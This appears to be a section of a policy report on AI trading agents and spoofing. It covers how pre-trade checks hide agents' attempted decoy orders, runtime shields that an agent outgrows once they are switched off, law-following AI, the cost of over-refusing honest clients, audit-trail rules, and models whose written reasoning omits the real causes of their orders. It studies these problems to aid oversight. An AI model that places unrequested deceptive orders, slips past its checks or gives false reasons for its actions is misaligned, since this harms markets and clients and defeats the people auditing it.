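Neither model set off an alert for decoys when given a lawful task, which is mildly reassuring. But the sessions were short, both models came from the same company and ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the alerts covered only a few specific patterns.

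### When zero alerts means nothing

We can learn very little about the models from the absence of self-matches under the checks. Sonnet tried to place 16 orders that would have matched its own, but the software rejected all such orders, so the alert for self-matches could not go off however many it tried.

The same thing happens with limits on size. *TradeGauntlet* raised an alert when a trader's suspicious orders on one side totaled at least three times the reference depth, but its checks capped that side at twice the depth. In the noon example, the agent can display at most 1,700 shares, and the alert needs 2,550. After the software accepts an order, fills and cancellations can only reduce the total, so the agent can't trigger the alert however it trades.

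If automated checks block every order that breaks a fixed rule, tests will show no violations of those rules, whatever the agent tries to do. A developer could easily present this result as evidence of good behavior, perhaps without realizing that the checks made it inevitable. The developer should count the orders that the checks rejected and run some tests with the checks switched off. Even then, a pattern of orders can satisfy fixed rules and still exploit the way prices respond.

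### Learning inside a shield

A developer can also use such limits during training. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained a program to sell 100,000 shares in one day on two simulated exchanges. Its reward was higher when it sold at better prices, subject to limits such as these for each minute and each exchange:

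shares sold ≤ 10% of the exchange's volume

lowest acceptable price ≥ best bid × (1 − 0.005)

This method is called constrained reinforcement learning because the program searches for the best result within the limits. During training, it lost reward whenever it proposed an order outside them. Separate software, the runtime shield, then corrected the order before it reached the market. If the program proposed selling 1,500 shares in a minute when the limit was 1,000, the shield sent an order for 1,000. The program received only the results of the corrected orders.

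Over 100 test days, the shielded program never broke a limit, while a program without a shield broke one an average of 1.7 times a day. On a $1 million sale, trading costs would average $215 with the shielded program and $205 with the unshielded one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Selling at an even pace would cost $280.

Training had taught the program to trade well behind the shield, but not to stay within the limit without it. When Borjigin and He switched the shield off mid-run, the program soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the limit. If a developer relies on a shield, the agent must have no way to switch it off or bypass it, for example through a second connection to the broker.

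The experiment doesn't show that a shield can prevent spoofing, because none of the limits concerned cancelled orders or misleading displays. The program also couldn't trade with itself, because it could only sell. That restriction may be more useful against decoy orders than the limits, since a program that can only sell can't place false bids to raise the price first.

Correcting an order is also riskier than rejecting it when the problem is deception, because a shield that cuts the agent's 10,000-share decoy to 1,700 shares still sends a decoy to the market. A shield can sensibly reduce an order to meet a volume limit, but it should reject any order that the client would not want filled.

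*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a similar layer for language models that trade crypto. The layer treats every order the model proposes as untrusted, and can block, shrink or split it. It was tuned to keep false blocks at or below 20% and successful attacks at or below 80%. Those targets are loose, but they make explicit an unavoidable tradeoff, because a check strict enough to stop more bad orders will also stop more good ones.

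### What honest traders lose

The checks hinder some traders much more than others. In *TradeGauntlet*, a display limit of twice the reference depth made almost no difference to simple programs that bought in small pieces. Under a tighter limit, equal to the reference depth, one of these programs filled 20 percentage points less of its order, and the larger market-makers could hardly trade.

A typical retail client would rarely notice the looser limit. At $10 a share, an account with $8,000 can buy 800 shares, less than half the 1,700 the agent may display. A client who really wants to sell 10,000 shares at $10.03 would have to show them a few at a time, as a careful seller would anyway.

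Market-makers can lose more from these checks because they constantly cancel and replace quotes. In simulated one-hour sessions, the strictest checks reduced one honest market-maker's average volume from 301 lots to 74. Most of the rejections came from the cancellation rule, which repeatedly locked the market-maker out of trading. If the gap between bids and offers widens as a result, other investors also pay more to trade.

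Alerts can also be wrong. One honest market-maker that replaced its quotes every 170 seconds set off an alert in 39 of 40 sessions. A detector trained on examples flagged another honest market-maker in 15 of 100 sessions. An alert does less harm than a rejected order, but somebody has to investigate it, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

Vague rules can have the same effect as strict software. In FindKnowDo's *CFTC Provides Guidance on Disruptive Practices (with Mocek Comment)*, a former CFTC head of enforcement warned that some commercial traders were avoiding the close because regulators might later call their trading "disorderly". An agent told to avoid anything disorderly might do the same, leaving fewer traders in the market when its price matters most.

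### Agents that follow the law

Fixed limits can't distinguish the client who wants 6,000 more shares from the one who wants to deceive a lender, because their orders are identical. An agent that understood the law might be able to tell them apart. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman".

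A law-following agent would refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. It would refuse a request to hold the price at $10.00, and it would also refuse to place a decoy order that nobody requested. The second refusal is especially valuable because there may be nobody to prosecute for such a decoy.

If only people can break the spoofing ban, an agent that follows the law literally could conclude that its own decoy orders are legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would close this loophole by placing legal duties directly on AI agents, so that an agent must avoid what would be illegal for a human. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the proposal's central innovation to be that an agent would have duties without becoming a legal person with rights. Even without such a law, a developer can tell the agent to treat every order as if a human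 trader had chosen it for the same reason.

Current language models can read statutes and judgments directly, so programmers may not have to translate each law into code, as earlier writers often assumed they would. An agent could therefore apply the *Phillips* test by assessing whether it would place the same order if nobody reacted to it. Its assessment might not match the real cause of its choice, which is one reason to keep the cruder checks on orders.

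Vague law is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule, but courts differ, and the agent may not know where a case would be heard. On real trades made to move a price, for example, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia has been more lenient than the one in New York. The prediction would also have to leave out improper considerations, such as the chance of hiding evidence. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't treat a decoy order as lawful just because nobody is likely to investigate over $400.

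O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report several other concerns. Someone must decide whether the agent follows a law's exact words or its purpose, and software would then apply that decision to everyone at once. Automatic compliance also resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. Legislators may have written a broad rule expecting officials to enforce it selectively.

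An agent that is too cautious would also refuse many honest clients. Suppose 200,000 clients each ask to buy shares near the close, and 1% of them want to manipulate the price. If the agent refuses 90% of the manipulators and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, it refuses 1,800 manipulators and 9,900 honest clients. These wrongful refusals are the main reason to ask the client a question before refusing. The agent can save outright refusal for requests with no plausible honest purpose, such as making a stock look actively traded.

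O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They argue most strongly for requiring obedience from agents that work for governments, and are unsure how much the law should require of private companies. One of their milder suggestions is to make developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them in tests. For a trading agent, the most useful figure would be how often it tries to place an order the client wouldn't want filled, including attempts the checks reject.

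## Records that would let others reconstruct an order

An audit trail is a record from which an order and the reasons for it can be reconstructed. Existing rules produce a good record of what happens once an order reaches the broker, but cover little of what happened before. For example, an exchange never receives the orders that a developer's checks reject, so its data can't be used to measure how often an agent tries to place a decoy. Only the developer could supply that information, and it may not have kept it.

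### What brokers and exchanges already record

SEC Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires a broker to make a memorandum of every order, including orders that are never executed. The memorandum must show the order's terms, the account, when the broker received the order and sent it on, and any change or cancellation. The broker would have a record that the client's account offered 10,000 shares at $10.03 at one o'clock and cancelled at two. But when a customer enters an order electronically, the broker only has to note that fact, and the note would be the same whether the client placed the order on a phone or an agent placed it while the client was asleep.

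The rule also covers "any other instruction, given or received" for a purchase or sale. A client who types "Buy 20,000 shares by the close" into the broker's own agent has arguably given the broker such an instruction. Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive. These probably include the client's messages and the agent's replies, but it is less clear whether they include notes the agent writes only for itself. Neither rule covers a prompt typed into another company's app, because the broker never receives it.

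Brokers must keep order memoranda and communications for three years, but they need to keep reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for only 18 months. A broker can therefore lawfully discard a report that flagged a decoy order while it still has the record of that order.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) combines reports from brokers and exchanges on US stock and options orders. It links each order's receipt, routing, changes, trades and cancellation into one history. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators can see raw data two days after the trading day and corrected, linked data after six. Regulators use CAT's records of cancelled orders to investigate layering and spoofing. Electronic blue sheets, an older system they still use, cover only completed trades and so would miss decoy orders that were cancelled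 before trading.

The CAT also gives each customer a coded identifier, so regulators can link one customer's trades across brokers. This could expose a client whose agent displays an offer at one broker while the client buys by hand at another. There is no similar identifier for AI models, so if 500 clients' accounts showed the same suspicious pattern, regulators could not tell from the CAT whether they all used the same model.

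The SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of American customers in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in February 2025 and made the change permanent in January 2026, so investigators now have to ask a broker who holds an account. The SEC has also allowed CAT data more than three years old to be deleted. On November 20, 2026, it proposed taking over the CAT from the exchanges and FINRA. Brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or its designee, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The proposal would therefore do little to help investigators find out what a client asked an agent to do.

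Its rules on clocks could be more useful. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and that comments are due by January 25, 2027. Suppose a company announces news at 2:15:00 and an agent cancels a sell order four seconds later. If the developer's clock is ten seconds slow, its log will show the agent cancelling before the news. An investigator could correct this by comparing the log with the broker's records, but only if both identify the same order.

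For futures, CFTC Rule 1.35 requires brokers and exchange members to record all orders, including cancelled ones, and generally to keep written messages that lead to a trade. A firm might argue that messages about a decoy order fall outside the rule because the decoy never trades. The CFTC could answer that the decoy helped other orders trade. Rule 1.31 governs how firms keep these records, but not which records they must make, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Final Rule Updates Recordkeeping Requirements*. Firms must keep most records for five years, and electronic records must remain readily accessible throughout, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023).

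European rules come closest to identifying the agent. Trading venues keep order data for five years, including identifiers for the person or algorithm within an investment firm that made the investment decision. Each algorithm's identifier must be unique to its set of code or trading strategy. If an investment firm ran the agent, a regulator could use the identifier to find the agent's other orders. But when a client connects an outside agent, no person or algorithm within the firm makes the decision, so the agent probably has no identifier.

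| Fact about the agent's offer | Do existing US rules require a record? |
|---|---|
| Time, price, size, account and cancellation | Yes |
| The client's goal | Probably, if the client gave it to the broker's own agent |
| Whether the client had turned off approvals | Possibly, as evidence that the client granted discretion |
| Model version and standing instructions | No |
| Market data the agent received | No |
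| Attempts rejected before they reached the broker | No |

These duties apply to regulated firms, so a developer that is neither a broker nor an investment adviser has no comparable duty under US securities law. If it registered as an adviser, it would have to record its clients' instructions and the orders it placed, and keep those records for five years. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses does not include securities trading. FINRA has suggested that brokers log what their agents do, but it has no authority over an unregulated developer.

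### A record for one order

The table shows a proposed minimum record, filled in for the offer at $10.03. The exact times, the version numbers, the rejected attempt and the alert are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At 12:00:00 the client typed "Buy 20,000 shares by the close, as cheaply as possible" | Intent: did the client ask for the offer? |
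| Approval setting | Off since the client opened the account | Responsibility: did the client have a chance to stop the order? |
| Model and prompt version | Model build 0611, standing instructions version 14, and a copy of the agent's memory at 12:59 | Responsibility: who made the design choices behind the order, and which other clients had the same version? |
| Market data | At 12:59:58, 900 shares bid for at $10.00, 800 offered at $10.02 and 1,200 at $10.03 | Intent: what could the agent expect the offer to do? |
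| Tool call | At 13:00:02, sell 10,000 at $10.03. The agent's stated reason was "rest an offer above the market" | Intent: what did the agent try to do, and why? |
| Pre-trade result | 15,000 shares rejected at 13:00:00 for exceeding a 10,000-share limit, then 10,000 accepted | Supervision: did the checks look for the right problem? |
| Fill | No shares sold. By 13:59:58 the agent had bought 20,000 at an average of $9.98 | Intent: did the client gain from an offer that never traded? |
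| Reason for cancelling | Cancelled at 14:00:07 with the reason "order complete" | Intent: did news, a price change or the last purchase prompt the cancellation? |
| Human intervention | None. The broker's software raised an alert at 14:01, and nobody had opened it by the close | Supervision: who knew about the offer, and when? |

The exchange's data would not include the rejected attempt. The attempt proves little by itself, since someone with 30,000 shares might reasonably try to sell 15,000. But the client never asked to sell any, and an agent that always displayed as many shares as the limit allowed would need a better explanation than "rest an offer above the market".

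The record should also include replies that the software could not read. In *TradeGauntlet*, the software treated an unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing. At least one such reply occurred in 98 of the 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 20 of the 240 with Sonnet 5.5. An investigator with only the final orders might conclude that the model had chosen to wait, when it had tried to place an order but used the wrong format.

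Records of the agent's decisions not to trade matter too. If an agent buys nothing until 3:50 and then pushes up the closing price, the investigator will want to know why it waited. A log that records only orders would have a gap of almost four hours.

When the agent runs in the broker's app, the broker can keep all nine fields. When the client connects an outside agent, the record is split between the broker's log and the outside software's log. The simplest way to link the two logs is for the broker to return an order number that the outside software stores beside the prompt. Without that number, an investigator would have to match the logs by time, which is unreliable when an agent places several orders a minute.

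### Replaying the afternoon

*TradeGauntlet* saved every reply from the models, so its software can reproduce each session exactly by feeding those replies back in, without running the models again. The rest of the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the saved replies lead to the same orders, rejections and fills.

An investigator could use the same method to check a real log. Other traders' decisions can't be rerun, but the saved replies should still produce the orders the broker received. If the broker received an offer for 10,000 shares and no saved reply produces it, part of the log is missing or someone has changed the log.

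To find out why the agent made the offer, the investigator has to run the model again, and it may not give the same answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the agent had a 5% chance of making the offer at one o'clock. The chance that it would make no offer in any of 20 reruns is

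0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Failing to reproduce the offer in 20 attempts would be no reason to doubt the log. Over 100 attempts, the chance of never seeing it falls to about 0.6%.

A developer can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable continuation, but some may remain because computers round their results. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. The difference affects the model's choice only when two continuations are almost equally probable, but one changed word can alter everything the model writes afterward.

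A larger problem is that the model may no longer be available. A model maker can update the model behind a product's name or retire it. Brokers must keep an order memorandum for three years, but US securities rules do not require a model maker to keep the model running for that long. A developer that uses the model through the model maker's servers has no copy. Investigators looking at an order two years later may have every prompt but be unable to test how the model would have responded to a different prompt. Model makers could solve this by keeping retired models available for investigations.

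### Whether the agent's reasons are the real ones

Agents built on language models often write a plan before acting, and a written plan to bring the price down would be damaging evidence. An explanation the agent gives the client a week later is much weaker evidence, because the model may be making up a plausible story from the order history.

Even reasoning written before the order can be incomplete. Researchers have repeatedly found that language models leave out things that affected their answers. In a typical experiment, a researcher adds a hint to a question, and the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint in its explanation. Models can also work out part of a problem without writing the steps down. Some model makers give developers only a summary of the reasoning, so those developers can't store the full text.

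An innocent explanation in the log therefore doesn't clear the agent, and the absence of one is weak evidence either way. An incriminating note is harder to dismiss, but it could still mislead if, for example, the model described a decoy order, rejected the idea, and then placed a genuine offer to sell. The investigator needs to read the whole passage and check the orders that followed it.

Suppose the agent recorded the same reason for every such offer, that it hoped to sell 10,000 shares at $10.03 and buy them back for less. The investigator compares 40 afternoons when agents with the same model and instructions made these offers while buying with 40 similar afternoons when clients held shares but the agents had nothing to buy. If that were the real reason, offers should appear in both groups, provided the clients' instructions allowed such trades. If they appear only when an agent is buying,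 the recorded reason is probably wrong.

That comparison uses real orders, but the afternoons will differ in other ways too. A replay can change one fact and keep the rest the same, as in the test with a promised seller. To test the note itself in a replay, the investigator can delete the plan to sell from the agent's context and run the next step many times. If the agent makes the offer just as often without the plan, the plan probably did not lead to it.

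Replays are also imperfect evidence, because the simulated market may not respond as the real one did. If the written plan, the pattern across many orders and the replays all suggest that the order was a decoy, the defense would have to rebut three different kinds of evidence.

### Storage and privacy

Suppose an agent wakes once a minute during the 390 minutes of regular US trading and adds 20 kilobytes to its log each time, or 7.8 megabytes a day. Over 250 trading days, agents for 200,000 clients would generate about 390 terabytes. If a broker kept three years of logs and paid two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $280,000 a year, or $1.40 per client. The broker could reduce this by storing the standing instructions once and recording only their version number at each step.

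Searching, linking and securing the data would probably cost much more than storing it. Those costs could also exceed estimates, as the CAT's have. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but its 2025 budget was initially over $248 million, and its 2026 budget is still about $156 million after cuts. The CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024, far more than the SEC had expected. Retail agents would add only a small fraction of that, but each entry would contain text, which is harder to standardize than a price.

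Much of that text would be private. A client might explain that the money is for a divorce or a parent's medical care. A central database of such conversations would be an obvious target for hackers. The head of the American Securities Association already called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall, even though the CAT has never contained clients' conversations.

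It would be safer to leave the text with the broker or developer and let regulators request it for a particular order. But the company under investigation would then hold the evidence. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that can't be overwritten or with a time-stamped history of every change and deletion. An unregulated developer could follow the same standard voluntarily.

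A developer could also send the broker a hash of each log entry when it places an order. A hash is a short code calculated from the entry, and in practice any change to the entry produces a different code. The broker could not read the client's message from the hash, but an investigator could later use the hash to check whether the developer had altered the entry. This check wouldn't detect an entry that was false or incomplete from the start.

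### Logs as evidence against their owners

A February 2026 ruling by a federal judge in New York makes it unlikely that a client who told an agent to prop up a price could keep the conversation confidential. A grand jury had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defenses. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Heppner's lawyers argued that prosecutors should not be allowed to read them.

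In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to collect what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but Rakoff decided that he had not sought it from Claude, which disclaims giving any. A separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

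The charges in the case concerned a person's false statements and self-serving deals. The opinion doesn't discuss market manipulation or whether software can have intent, although a law-firm note has presented the case as a ruling on manipulation by AI. The ruling matters for trading agents because their logs contain the same kind of conversation. A client who types "keep the price at $10.00" isn't seeking legal advice, so a claim of privilege would be weaker than Heppner's.

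*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the ruling flawed and warns that it threatens access to the legal services that AI tools can provide. That concern is reasonable for someone who uses AI to understand a criminal charge or translate a letter to a lawyer. Another federal court reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and protected work that a litigant had prepared with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. Neither the criticism nor that decision would do much to protect a trading log, because the log is kept to run an account rather than to prepare for a lawsuit.

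Developers have a similar problem. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, so a developer might be able to protect an analysis of suspicious orders by having its lawyers commission it. The underlying logs would remain ordinary business records that prosecutors could obtain. Destroying those logs to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but an unregulated developer can generally choose not to create them. A cautious lawyer might recommend that, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary logging.

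But an honest client may need the log most. In the sample record, the client's best evidence is that the instruction mentioned only buying and that the client never saw the offer that followed. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and the broker's letter arrives after 60, the client has only an order history in which an offer of 10,000 shares disappears nine seconds after the last purchase. Developers should therefore let clients download their own records.
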